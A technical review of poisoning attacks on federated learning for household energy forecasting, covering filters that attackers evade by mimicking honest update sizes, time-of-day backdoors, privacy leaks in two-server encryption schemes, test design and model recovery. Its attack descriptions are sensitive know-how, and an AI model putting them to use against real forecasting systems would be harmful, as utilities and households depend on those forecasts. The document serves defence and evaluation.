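The crudest attacks are the easiest to screen out because they rely on unusually large updates. Zhang and Sikdar showed this with a model that sorts voltage signals into five categories, such as normal supply and a voltage dip. The attacker tried to make the model mistake one kind of disturbance for another. When the attacker enlarged its updates to increase their influence, the rule that discards updates with the largest and smallest norms stopped the attack in eight of nine settings.

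They then designed an attack that usually passed the filter by keeping its updates close in size to honest ones. With two of ten sites compromised and six taking part in each round, the model made the intended mistake in 77% of cases, averaged over 100 rounds. It classified more than 99% of the other signals correctly, so a check on those categories would have found nothing unusual. A single compromised site wasn't enough, even though most of its updates passed the filter, because honest updates outweighed them.

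The trimmed mean resisted this attack better. The success rate with two compromised sites fell to 20%, and the attack failed completely when all ten sites took part in every round. But an older attack designed against the trimmed mean reached 88% with three compromised sites. Which attack works therefore depends on the filter, and an operator can't assume that an attacker will choose one that fails.

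Such attacks don't require much knowledge or coordination. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) simulated compromised clients that never communicate with each other and have no information about which defence the server uses. Each client uses only its own data and the global models it has received. With 20% of the clients compromised, the attack got past eight defences.

The damage varied widely between defences. On handwritten digits, a clean model was about 95% accurate. The attack cut accuracy by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, and by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum that averages several updates. Under four newer defences, accuracy fell by about 80 points, almost as much as with no defence. The older defences aren't a safe choice either, because accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 51 points on a set of colour photographs.

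Both studies used classifiers, so their percentages are a poor guide to the size of an error in kilowatt-hours. The weakness they exploit probably carries over to forecasting, since a filter will accept a poisoned update that looks like an honest one. Poisoned updates may be even easier to hide in household forecasting. In most of Mouri and colleagues' tests, the clients had similar data, whereas real homes vary widely, so the range of plausible updates is wider.

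### Replies from the defenders

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that strictly bounds how far attackers can shift the average, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. In its experiments, the rule neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy very little when there was no attack. It predates XFED and isn't among the defences that Mouri and colleagues tested, so neither paper shows how well it would work against that attack. Attackers can also still do some damage while staying within the bound.

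Zhang and Sikdar suggest watching clients over time and holding back an update until several independent clients show the same trend. This could expose a client whose behaviour changes suddenly, but it would also delay legitimate updates from a household whose readings change because it has just bought an electric car. Zhang and Sikdar also propose generating artificial test data from the global model if the server has no real data, but warn that an already poisoned model would generate misleading tests.

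Other defences start from something the server already trusts. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows of at least two honest clients, and groups the updates around them. To reduce false alarms, it then tries to recover honest outliers by checking whether a chain of intermediate values can connect them to the group. The method relies on the observation that attackers usually differ more from honest clients than honest clients differ from one another, which may not hold when only a few homes have solar panels or batteries.

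In FLTrust, the one defence that largely withstood XFED, the server trains on a small trusted data set of its own and gives little weight to updates that point in a different direction from its result. On the handwritten digits, XFED lowered FLTrust's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping such a data set breaks a basic principle of federated learning, under which the server holds no client data.

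That objection is weaker for electricity readings than for private messages or photographs, because a utility can use readings from its own buildings or from customers who volunteer them, without reducing anyone else's privacy. Making the trusted set representative is harder. If it comes only from offices and homes without solar panels, the server will flag honest solar homes as suspicious, and it will have no readings that could show the mistake.

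## Encrypting updates, and proving facts about them unopened

Most screening rules require the server to read each client's update, and an update can reveal the readings behind it. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Dong and colleagues converted consumption data into an image and simulated an attacker who had only the gradients, the slopes that training computes. The attacker reconstructed the data after 10 iterations. Encryption can prevent this, but it also keeps the server from screening the updates.

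### Three kinds of encryption

*Encryption in transit*, such as TLS, protects an update on its way to the server. The server decrypts the update on arrival, so it can screen the update and try to reconstruct the readings.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In the simplest kind, anyone can combine two encrypted values into an encryption of their sum:

$$\text{Enc}(a) \oplus \text{Enc}(b) = \text{Enc}(a+b)$$

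The server adds up the encrypted updates without reading them, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the total. The key holder could also decrypt single updates, so the server that receives them must not have the key. The Paillier scheme can only add encrypted numbers, while CKKS, a newer scheme, can also multiply them, with small rounding errors.

*Secure aggregation* reveals only the sum of the updates. It can be done with homomorphic encryption, random masks or secret sharing. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) compares these three methods for factories that coordinate their electricity demand.

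Homomorphic encryption makes tampering easier if nothing else protects the message. An outsider can combine a client's encrypted 0.50 with an encrypted 5.00, raising the total by 5.00 without decrypting anything. Encrypted updates therefore still need hashes and signatures.

### Masks that cancel

Three clients, A, B and C, have weights of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its weight and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 7.31, A and C on −2.84, and B and C on 4.06.

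| Client | Weight | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | +7.31 − 2.84 | 4.95 |
| B | 0.50 | −7.31 + 4.06 | −2.75 |
| C | 0.52 | +2.84 − 4.06 | −0.70 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

The server divides 1.50 by three and gets the correct mean, 0.50. Real systems convert the weights to whole numbers and let the totals wrap around at a fixed maximum, like a car's odometer, so that a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range.

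If C loses its connection before sending, the masks of A and B don't cancel, and their masked weights add up to 2.20 instead of 0.98. Practical systems prepare for this by giving the other clients pieces of each client's secrets, which the remaining clients can combine to remove the leftover masks. The sum protects C's weight only if A and B don't collude, because together they can subtract their own weights from 1.50 to find C's.

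### A false value behind the masks

Suppose C wants to raise the mean to 1.00. It enters 2.02 instead of 0.52, applies the same masks and sends 0.80. The total is now 3.00, so the mean is 1.00.

The server receives 4.95, −2.75 and 0.80. Comparing these messages would mislead it, because the false update is the only one that looks like a plausible weight. The same three messages would also result if A had entered 2.02 and C had entered 0.48, with masks of 5.00, −2.07 and 1.75. The server may detect the jump in the mean and discard the round, but it can't identify whom to exclude, and C can do the same in the next round.

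In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a general conflict between privacy methods, which are designed to make updates indistinguishable, and screening for poisoned updates, which depends on telling them apart.

### Energy forecasts with encrypted updates

Dong and colleagues used *multiparty computation*, in which several computers calculate a result together from inputs that none of them can see. Their version relies on Shamir secret sharing. In a simple case with three servers, each client expresses its weight in hundredths, picks a random straight line that has this value at zero, and gives each server one point on the line.

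| Client | Secret line | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 − 3X | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| B | 50 + 7X | 57 | 64 | 71 |
| C | 52 + 5X | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Sum | 150 + 9X | 159 | 168 | 177 |

Each server adds up its points, and the servers then find the line through the three sums, which starts at 150. One point reveals nothing about where a line starts, but two points determine the whole line, so two colluding servers could read every update. Dong and colleagues suggest having organisations with conflicting interests run the servers.

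The method needs a majority of the computing parties to be honest, but it doesn't assume that clients are. If one of three servers miscalculates on purpose, the others detect this and stop. The method doesn't check the weights clients enter, so it accepts a false weight like any other input.

For 30 Irish households, the secure calculation took 1.08 seconds per round when three servers did the computing. When the households did it themselves, it took 0.16 to 0.39 seconds in groups of three to five, and 488 seconds with all 30 together. These times are optimistic because they assume that the software reads each weight as one value. It actually needed three, which makes the calculation two to three times slower. The times are also optimistic because messages between the test machines took only about a millisecond.

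Small groups are fast but weaken privacy, because two attackers in a group of three can work out the third household's update. If three of the 30 households are attackers and the system forms one random group of three per round, there is about an 87% chance that two of them will share a group with an honest household at least once in 100 rounds.

Dong and colleagues also had three of the 30 clients add 0.2 to their weights in every round. The error rose by 9% over more than 1,000 rounds, less than it did with ordinary federated averaging. They attribute the smaller rise to the randomly changing groups, not the encryption.

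*Smart Grid IoT Framework for Predicting Energy Consumption* (Jerkovic, Sarkar and Ali, 2025) uses CKKS without a central server. Edge devices train models on data from nearby smart meters and pass the encrypted weights around a ring. Each device starts its own ring by encrypting its weights with its own key. The other devices add their weights in turn, and the device that started the ring decrypts the total.

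In a simulation with 100 devices and household data from London, a run took 25 seconds per device, and encryption took up 0.08% of that time. Encryption more than doubled the memory needed for the model, but communication was the larger burden. Each device's encrypted model of about 2 MB has to pass through all the others, which adds up to 200 MB of traffic per device and 20 GB across the network. The total grows with the square of the number of devices, so 1,000 devices would exchange about 2 TB.

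Jerkovic and colleagues' framework assumes that households are fully trusted, that their meters cannot be altered, and that edge devices follow the protocol even if they are curious. A dishonest edge device could add 5.50 to the encrypted total instead of 0.50. It could also add different values in different rings, so that its neighbours ended up with different global models. Privacy also depends on the devices not colluding, because the device that starts a ring can learn its neighbour's weights if the next device along shows it the running total.

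*SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system for forecasting electric-vehicle charging, which uses masks that sum to zero. After a one-time key exchange, the system adds no communication to the training rounds. The masks made an attacker's reconstruction of the private data 8 to 15 times less correlated with the real data. The threat model covers only a curious server that follows the protocol, so the system has no defence against a poisoned update.

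### Proving that a hidden update is small

A server can't shorten an update that it can't read, but it can require proof that the client has kept within a limit. The client first makes a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the client can't change them later. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, is

$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

where $w$ is the weight as a whole number, $r$ is a secret random number, and $g$ and $h$ are public values. Multiplying the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their weights, which others can use to check the total that the server announces.

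The client then attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weight is within the limit. Suppose the global weight is 0.45 and no client may change it by more than 0.20. Client C can't produce a valid proof for 2.02, so the server excludes that update. Client C can still produce one for 0.65, which moves the mean of the three clients to 0.543. The limit should apply to the change from the global model, not to the weight itself, so that it can catch a reversed sign.

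*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation on a single server. Malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their values within the permitted range. The system calculates a sum in three rounds of messages, however many clients there are, while the best earlier system with the same protection needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients. The server has to wait for slow devices in each round. Some other systems must abandon the calculation when they detect a malicious client, which gives an attacker an easy way to stop training.

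Ma and colleagues chose their test settings for at most 5% malicious clients, but one attacker in a group of ten is 10%. Their method also requires the server to follow the protocol.

A limit on each update doesn't help much if one client can submit ten. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which also uses commitments and size proofs, suggests preventing this with a type of group signature that can show that two submissions came from the same client without revealing which client.

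### Two servers that must not collude

Size proofs cover each update separately. To compare hidden updates with one another or with a reference, several designs split the work between two servers and assume that the servers don't pool their data.

In one such design, ShieldFL, the first server holds the encrypted updates. To compare a client's update $x$ with the previous global update $y$, it adds the same random mask $r$ to both. The second server decrypts the masked values and calculates their similarity. Wu and colleagues found that the second server can also subtract them:

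$$(x + r) - (y + r) = x - y$$

If $x$ is 0.05, $y$ is 0.02 and the mask is 7.00, the second server sees 7.05 and 7.02 and learns that $x$ and $y$ differ by 0.03. Every client receives $y$, so if one client passes it to the second server, that server can work out everyone's update.

Wu and colleagues fix this by masking the result instead of the inputs. The first server multiplies the encrypted values, which CKKS allows, and adds a fresh mask to the product before the second server decrypts it. This also cuts exchanges between the servers from four to two.

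They argue that using different masks for $x$ and $y$ would make the calculation wrong. In fact, it can still work:

$$(x+r)(y+s) = xy + sx + ry + rs$$

The first server has both masks and the encrypted forms of $x$ and $y$, so it can subtract the last three terms. Separate masks would therefore also have fixed this leak, but they would not have reduced the number of exchanges.

The repaired scheme is designed to withstand malicious clients, but it needs a trusted centre to create the keys, and a malicious server can still falsify the result. Wu and colleagues say the updates would stay private even if a server were malicious, but their proof covers only servers that follow the protocol. A malicious first server could apparently request the similarity between a client's update and an invented one that is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. That similarity equals the client's value in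 that position. The second server would see only masked numbers, so it wouldn't detect the attack.

Another two-server design, LSFL, fails if a single client colludes with a server, as Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, explain. Each client sends $w_i + \epsilon_i$ to one server and $w_i - \epsilon_i$ to the other. For screening, the second server calculates

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_i - \epsilon_i) - \bar{w}$$

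where $\bar{w}$ is the mean, and sends the results to the first. If client 1 tells the first server what it sent to the second, the first server can work out $\bar{w}$ from $d_1$, and then every other client's weights.

A similar weakness seems to affect *DP2Guard*, a design for industrial devices by Han, Li and colleagues (2025). Each client splits its update into two masked parts and sends one to each server. The first server subtracts the average of the parts it receives from each part and forwards the results to the second server. When the second server adds the parts it holds, it gets each client's update minus the same amount for every client. It therefore knows exactly how any two updates differ, and if one client reveals its own update, the server can work out all the others.

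Wu and colleagues also cite published work that breaks a third design, PEFL. Given this record, an operator should be wary of any new two-server scheme that outside cryptographers haven't examined.

### Sums by group

A server can also screen the sums of small groups. If it pairs the ten clients from the earlier example, with the tenth sending 5.50, the pair means are 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.495 and 3.005. The server drops the last pair and gets a mean of 0.499. It never sees any individual update, but it discards an honest client's update along with the attacker's.

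Larger groups protect privacy better, but they dilute the false value, and the server loses more honest updates when it drops a group. With two groups of five, the means are 0.496 and 1.504, and the comparison alone doesn't show which is wrong. Changing the groups each round can gradually identify the attacker, but the server must not receive several groupings of the same updates, because it could work out all three values from the sums A + B, A + C and B + C.

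Herath and colleagues combine groups with two servers and a credit score for each client. In image classification tests with up to 30% malicious clients, their system kept its accuracy where plain averaging failed. It added 56 milliseconds and about 1 MB of communication per round, far less than most cryptographic methods add.

### Does differential privacy stop poisoning?

*Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about a single client from the finished model. In a common version, used by Tariq and colleagues, the server clips each client's change and adds random noise to the result. The table shows each step for the ten clients, with a starting global weight of 0.45, the tenth client at 5.50, and a clipping limit of 0.20.

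| Protection | New global weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Noise only | 1.00, plus or minus the noise |
| Clipping only | 0.515 |
| Clipping and noise | 0.515, plus or minus the noise |

The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't push the weight back towards 0.50. Enough noise to drown out a small poisoned change would drown out honest changes too. In image tests in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), accuracy fell and training slowed as the noise increased. A strong privacy guarantee limits how much one client can change the outcome, but the limit loosens as more clients collude.

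Clipping helps only if somebody enforces it, because an attacker can skip that step in systems where clients clip their own updates. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot inspect individual updates, so it needs proofs that each one is within the size limit.

### What a proof of training can prove

A client can stay within a size limit and still invent its update. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would rule that out. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines it as a proof that the client knows a data set matching its commitment and a model that a stated algorithm produced from those data. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the verifier needs a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the data and an exact description of the training program, including how it chooses random numbers. In a federated forecast, the starting model would be the current global model, and the data would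 be the household's readings.

Three claims about an update are easy to confuse. The table shows which are true for each of the four clients when the global weight is 0.45 and the limit on changes is 0.20.

| Client | The update is within bounds | It was computed correctly from committed data | The data are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on true readings and gets 0.50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores its true readings and writes 5.50 | No | No | Yes |
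| Ignores its true readings and writes 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trains on inputs that are 20% too low and gets 0.625 | Yes | Yes | No |

A size proof supports the first claim, and a proof of training supports the second. No calculation on the readings can establish the third. A proof could show that each reading carries the meter's signature, but the meter may have measured the wrong thing.

Fu and colleagues call their consensus method "zero-knowledge proof of training", but it proves something narrower. A trusted organisation, the task publisher, sets up the proof system. Each round then has five steps:

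1. Each client trains a model on its own data and commits to it.
2. The task publisher sends the client a test set.
3. The client runs its model on the test set and creates a proof of its accuracy.
4. All clients check the proofs, starting with the highest claimed accuracy. The first client whose proof gets two-thirds of the votes becomes the leader.
5. The leader checks the other proofs, averages the accepted models and records the result.

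The proof shows that the committed model reaches the stated accuracy on the test set, but not how the client arrived at the weights or what data it used. A backdoor that leaves test accuracy unchanged would therefore pass. Clients commit before they see the test set, so they can't train on it in the first round, but they could in later rounds unless the publisher changes the test set.

In Fu and colleagues' main security test, a third of the clients claimed false accuracies to become leader and replace the global model with random numbers. The system's accuracy didn't suffer. But an attacker with an accurate model could still become leader, and no proof covers the leader's average. Fu and colleagues intend to hide the models from everyone except the leader, so nobody else could repeat the calculation.

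For a small image classifier on a laptop, creating a proof took about 195 seconds and checking it took about 5, after an initial setup of 204 seconds. Over 100 rounds, creating and checking proofs would add more than five hours, and a home energy manager would probably be slower than a laptop. Proving the training itself would take much more computing, because training passes through the data many times and adjusts the weights after each step.

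In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that its model's error on its own data is below a threshold, without revealing the error. This could improve Sievers and colleagues' defence, in which the server trusts the validation loss that each client reports. A client could no longer misreport the result of the error calculation, but it could still use false readings chosen to suit a false model.

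### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, a *trusted execution environment*, that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a hash of the program so that others can check which program is running. *PoCoFL* (2026) cites several designs that use such hardware in federated learning, including one that uses attestation against Byzantine participants.

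On the server, such hardware could make it easier to screen updates while keeping them private. Clients would encrypt their updates for the protected area, where the program would decrypt them, apply a rule such as the median, and release only the result. On a client device, attestation could show that the approved training program had run, and it would take far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

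Everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these protected areas. Herath and colleagues also mention hardware dependence and difficulty scaling as drawbacks. Cheap household devices may not have a suitable chip, so a utility could more easily start with its own server. Attestation on a client device also does not check the meter.

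## Testing the defences, and recovering from an attack

No single protection stops every attack, so an operator has to find out how a particular combination performs on its own clients. A useful test has five steps:

1. State what the attacker can change, and what share of the clients and of the average the attacker controls.
2. Measure the error without an attack, both for the federated model and for clients that train alone.
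3. Run every attack with every defence switched on and off.
4. Let the attacker adapt to the defence, and repeat the attacks.
5. Report the errors of honest clients by hour and season.

The third step takes the most computing. Testing three attacks and a run without an attack against every combination of three defences, each on or off, takes 32 runs. Repeating each run with five random placements of the attackers brings the total to 160, which is feasible for small forecasting models. The attacks should include an altered message, a replayed model and a false average from the server, since hashes and ledgers are meant to guard against these.

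### How the choices can flatter a system

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found weak tests in many. About 40% used only simple attacks, about half gave all clients a similar mix of data, and only 4% reported results for individual clients.

Researchers often assume that 20% of clients are malicious. In a simulation with some 300,000 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, that would mean 60,000 compromised devices. When Khan and colleagues reduced the share to below 2%, their attack had no effect even on plain averaging. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues for testing with realistic shares and access. But a small share isn't a safe assumption for energy devices, because one default password may give an attacker access to thousands of identical ones. The share of clients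 that use the most common device would be a better starting point.

Tiny groups make attacks look worse. They can also make a defence look more effective than it is, as when Sievers and colleagues enlarged their groups but kept only one attacker in each, which reduced the attacker's share of the group.

**The baselines.** Each comparison answers a different question.

| Compare | With | The difference measures |
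|---|---|---|
| Federated model, no attack | Clients training alone | The benefit of federating |
| Federated model with the defence, no attack | The same without the defence | What the defence costs or gains by itself |
| Attacked model, no defence | Federated model, no attack | The damage |
| Attacked model with the defence | Model with the same defence, no attack | The damage that remains |

Without the second comparison, an operator could mistake the benefit of personalising a model for protection against an attack.

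**The damage an attack does depends on the data used in the test.** In Khan and colleagues' tests of the trimmed mean, the same kind of attack cut accuracy by less than 1% on handwritten digits and by up to 50% on colour photographs. On pictures of clothing, making clients' data differ more from one another lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one. A test of energy forecasting therefore needs to cover more than one region and use real households as clients, including some with solar panels and batteries.

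**The attacker's knowledge.** FLDetector flags clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones. In tests on handwritten digits, it caught every attacker who made no attempt to evade it. When Khan and colleagues adapted the attack to evade it, FLDetector missed 80% to 100% of the attackers.

A reported average over all clients can look better than most clients' results. On handwriting from 300 people, an attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individuals' accuracy was lower still. A test period can also leave out entire seasons. Sievers and colleagues tested on 10% of three years of data, or about 110 days. If those were the last 110 days, they ran from mid-March to the end of June and included no Australian summer.

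### A backdoor in a daily average

Suppose a forecast is off by an average of 0.200 kWh in each of the day's 48 half-hours. A backdoor then raises the error by 48% in the four half-hours between 10:30 and 12:30. The new daily average, relative to the old one, is

$$\frac{44 \times 1 + 4 \times 1.48}{48} = 1.04$$

| Period | Error before | Error with the backdoor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half-hour from 10:30 to 12:30 | 0.200 kWh | 0.296 kWh | +48% |
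| Each of the other 44 half-hours | 0.200 kWh | 0.200 kWh | 0% |
| Daily average | 0.200 kWh | 0.208 kWh | +4% |

An operator could easily mistake a 4% rise for the effect of unusual weather. If the backdoor acts only in summer, the yearly average rises by 1%. A report by half-hour shows four neighbouring values nearly 50% higher than the rest, and a report by season shows when the fault is active.

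Real forecast errors vary through the day, so the amount by which a daily average dilutes the attack's effect also varies. Combining Sievers and colleagues' figures for the learned backdoor suggests that the whole-day RMSE for net load rises by roughly 6%, compared with 26% inside the window. For solar, the whole-day rise would be about 37%, which would be visible even in a daily average.

Half-hourly reports also produce false alarms. Forty-eight half-hours in four seasons make 192 figures, and if each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal without an attack, about ten will. A real time-of-day backdoor should affect neighbouring half-hours and reappear on new data. It is fairest to compare the new model with the last trusted version on the same readings, because the weather then affects both equally.

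### What a forecast error costs

The cost of a forecast error depends on what people or machines do with the forecast. *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021) measures it as the operating cost with the wrong forecast minus the cost with a perfect one. The method runs many simulated forecasts through a 24-hour generation schedule and calculates the cost for each hour. An operator could do the same with the forecasts from an attack test.

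A home battery that charges overnight will hold too little energy if the forecast underestimates load or overestimates solar output. The opposite error leaves it too full, so the home may export surplus energy at the feed-in price. *Using solar and load predictions in battery scheduling at the residential level* (2018) identifies undercharging as the more expensive mistake.

RMSE is therefore an imperfect guide to cost. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) describes a battery that can buy 1 MWh in one period and sell it in the next, at a trading cost of 4. The figures imply true prices of 5 and 10, so trading earns a profit of 1. A forecast of 7 and 14 leads the battery to trade. A forecast of 7 and 10 has a much smaller mean squared error, 2 instead of 10, but the predicted price difference of 3 doesn't cover the trading cost, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing. The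 paper also proves that an error in the shape of the daily price curve costs money directly, whereas an error in its overall level matters much less. A time-of-day backdoor in a price forecast would change that shape.

Estimates of the losses from forecast errors vary widely. In *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025), replacing perfect price forecasts with commercial ones cut a battery's revenue over about a month by 7% in the day-ahead auction (from €41,400 to €38,400) and by 34% in the intraday auction (from €24,500 to €16,100). *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) finds that batteries with long storage durations are more exposed to forecast errors. *Assessing the Economics of Customer-Sited Multi-Use Energy Storage* (2017) found only small profit losses, but its simulated errors averaged zero and were capped at 20%, and an attacker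 has no reason to keep to either limit.

None of these papers prices a poisoned load or solar forecast, but a rough calculation is possible. If a forecast has a consistent error $b$ and a random error of typical size $s$, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2$$

The learned solar backdoor raised the RMSE in its window from 0.117 to 0.173. If the whole increase came from a consistent overestimate $b$, then $b$ would be $\sqrt{0.173^2 - 0.117^2}$, or about 0.13. For a home whose panels produce at most 2 kWh per half-hour, that is about 0.25 kWh, assuming the readings were scaled to run from 0 to 1.

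Across 10,000 such homes, the grid operator would be short of 2,500 kWh in each half-hour, which is 5 MW for two hours, or 10 MWh in total. If replacement energy costs €100 per MWh more at short notice, the extra cost is about €1,000 a day. Each household is short of only 1 kWh, which it would hardly notice. Independent random errors would largely cancel across that many homes, but a shared faulty model produces the same error in every home at the same time.

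### Setting an alarm threshold

Any screening rule needs a threshold above which an update counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also excludes more honest clients. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) notes that it is hard to filter enough to stop the poisoning without harming training and accuracy.

Suppose a utility has 1,000 clients, 20 of them attackers. If excluding an honest client costs one unit and missing an attacker costs $c$ units, the total cost is

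$$\text{cost} = \text{honest clients excluded} + c \times \text{attackers missed}$$

The table compares three thresholds, with invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Honest clients excluded | Attackers missed | Cost if $c=1$ | Cost if $c=5$ | Cost if $c=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 100 | 108 | **158** |
| Medium | 20 | 6 | 26 | **50** | 200 |
| Loose | 5 | 12 | **17** | 65 | 365 |

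The medium threshold is best when a missed attacker costs between 2.5 and about 20 times as much as an excluded honest client. The operator can measure false alarms in runs without an attack and missed attackers in runs with an adaptive attack, and estimate $c$ from the cost of forecast errors.

Even at the medium threshold, 20 of the 34 flagged clients are honest. If only two of the 1,000 clients were attackers, more than nine in ten of those flagged would be honest. An alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect a device or suspend it briefly, but poor grounds for removing it permanently.

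Waiting for repeated alarms helps if the alarms are independent. At the medium threshold, an honest client has a 2% chance of a false alarm in each round, but less than a one in 1,000 chance of three in ten rounds. An attacker with a 70% chance of detection per round would almost certainly trigger three in ten rounds. But the alarms for an unusual household are not independent. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that robust methods can mistake unusual users for bad updates. If 100 of the honest homes have batteries and account for 15 of the 20 false alarms, the system excludes 15% of battery homes but about 0.6% of the others. The operator should therefore count false alarms separately for each type of home.

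The formula also assumes that six missed attackers do six times as much harm as one. If one is enough to plant a backdoor, the strict threshold isn't adequate either, because each of the 20 attackers has a 10% chance of escaping detection, so the chance that at least one escapes is 88%. In that case, the system also needs a limit on how far any single client can move the average.

### Freezing the model and finding the first bad round

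Once an alarm proves genuine, the operator should stop training, block new model versions and save all records before routine deletion removes them. In the meantime, households can still get forecasts from a model trained only on their own readings, or use their consumption at the same hour a week earlier as the forecast.

The next task is to find out when the attack began. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a server may not be able to return to a clean model because it doesn't know in which round the attack started. If the server has kept every global model, it can test each one's forecasts hour by hour against trusted readings. If a fault persists once it has appeared, the server can test the middle round and keep halving the remaining range, which finds the start among 100 rounds in about seven tests. If a backdoor fades and returns, the server has to test every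 model.

A slow attack has no obvious starting point. In the earlier example of small pushes, the global weight drifted from 0.50 to 0.70 because honest training removed only 1% of the error in each round. A test that detects only errors above 0.02 would find nothing until round 11, and restoring the round 10 model would leave an error of 0.019. The operator should restore a model from before the attacker's first update, or at least from well before the first visible fault.

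*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice with a method called Crab. Crab estimates how strongly the detected attackers have influenced each stored model and returns to the latest one for which this estimate is below a set limit. In tests with 40 rounds of training, it went back to rounds 5 to 7 when there were few attackers, and to rounds 2 or 3 when half the clients were malicious. In the second case, it raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 47% to 88%, compared with 93% for complete retraining. A looser limit saved more rounds, but the model it returned to already contained the backdoor.

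Going back saved little work in those tests. It would save more if an intruder took over a client late in training.

### Removing the client's influence

Excluding the attacker from future rounds doesn't undo the damage to the model. Experiments in the survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) showed that what a model has learned from a client fades very slowly after the client leaves.

Subtracting the attacker's past updates doesn't restore the model. Suppose the correct global weight is 0.50 and the attacker raises it to 1.00. Honest training then halves the error, bringing the weight to 0.75. If the server now subtracts the attacker's 0.50, the weight falls to 0.25, which is as far below the correct value as 0.75 was above it. The honest clients' correction was a response to the attack, so it becomes an error once the attack is removed. Cao and colleagues saw the same problem when they rebuilt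 models from the honest clients' old updates without adjusting them. The rebuilt models performed close to random guessing.

Their own method, FedRecover, adjusts each old update to the recovered model:

$$\hat{u} = u + H(\hat{w} - w)$$

Here $u$ is the client's stored update, $w$ is the global weight when the client sent it, $\hat{w}$ is the recovered weight, and $H$ estimates how much the update changes when the weight changes. In the example, an honest client sent $-0.25$ when the weight was 1.00, and $H$ is $-0.5$. At a recovered weight of 0.50, the estimate is $-0.25 + 0.25 = 0$, which is correct. To keep estimation errors from building up, honest clients calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. In a test with 40 attackers among 100 clients, the recovered model was as accurate as a retrained one, and the method saved the clients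 88% of the work on average.

FedEraser, from *Federated Unlearning* (2020), also corrects stored updates, and its designers expected it to be four times as fast as retraining. *FedUP* (2025) removes selected weights using only the clients' models from the last round, and is designed for cases where just under half the clients are malicious. A method in *Federated Unlearning* (2022) requires the departing client to reverse its own training first, which an attacker is unlikely to do.

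*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of recovering a poisoned model, using handwritten digits and six attackers among 20 clients. Its own method, FAUN, averages each attacker's last ten updates, uses a small clean data set to make that average as harmful as possible, and subtracts the result from the model while honest clients continue training. Before recovery, one attack had reduced accuracy to 70.4%, and a separate backdoor worked 99.8% of the time.

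| Method | Accuracy after the first attack | Backdoor success | Time to recover from the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete retraining | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 0.5% | 790 s |

FAUN's speed advantage is less convincing than it looks, because FAUN ran for 50 rounds and retraining ran for 200. At the same speed per round, 50 rounds of retraining would take about 100 seconds, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how accurate the model would be at that point. Khan and colleagues made this sort of comparison for FedRecover, and found that retraining was at least as accurate as FedRecover when both used the same number of real client updates (for instance, 80% against 76%).

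Recovery also depends on correctly identifying the attackers. In Khan and colleagues' test, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy when the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 30% of honest clients, compared with 82% without an attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) shows that attackers who remain in the system can also target the recovery process.

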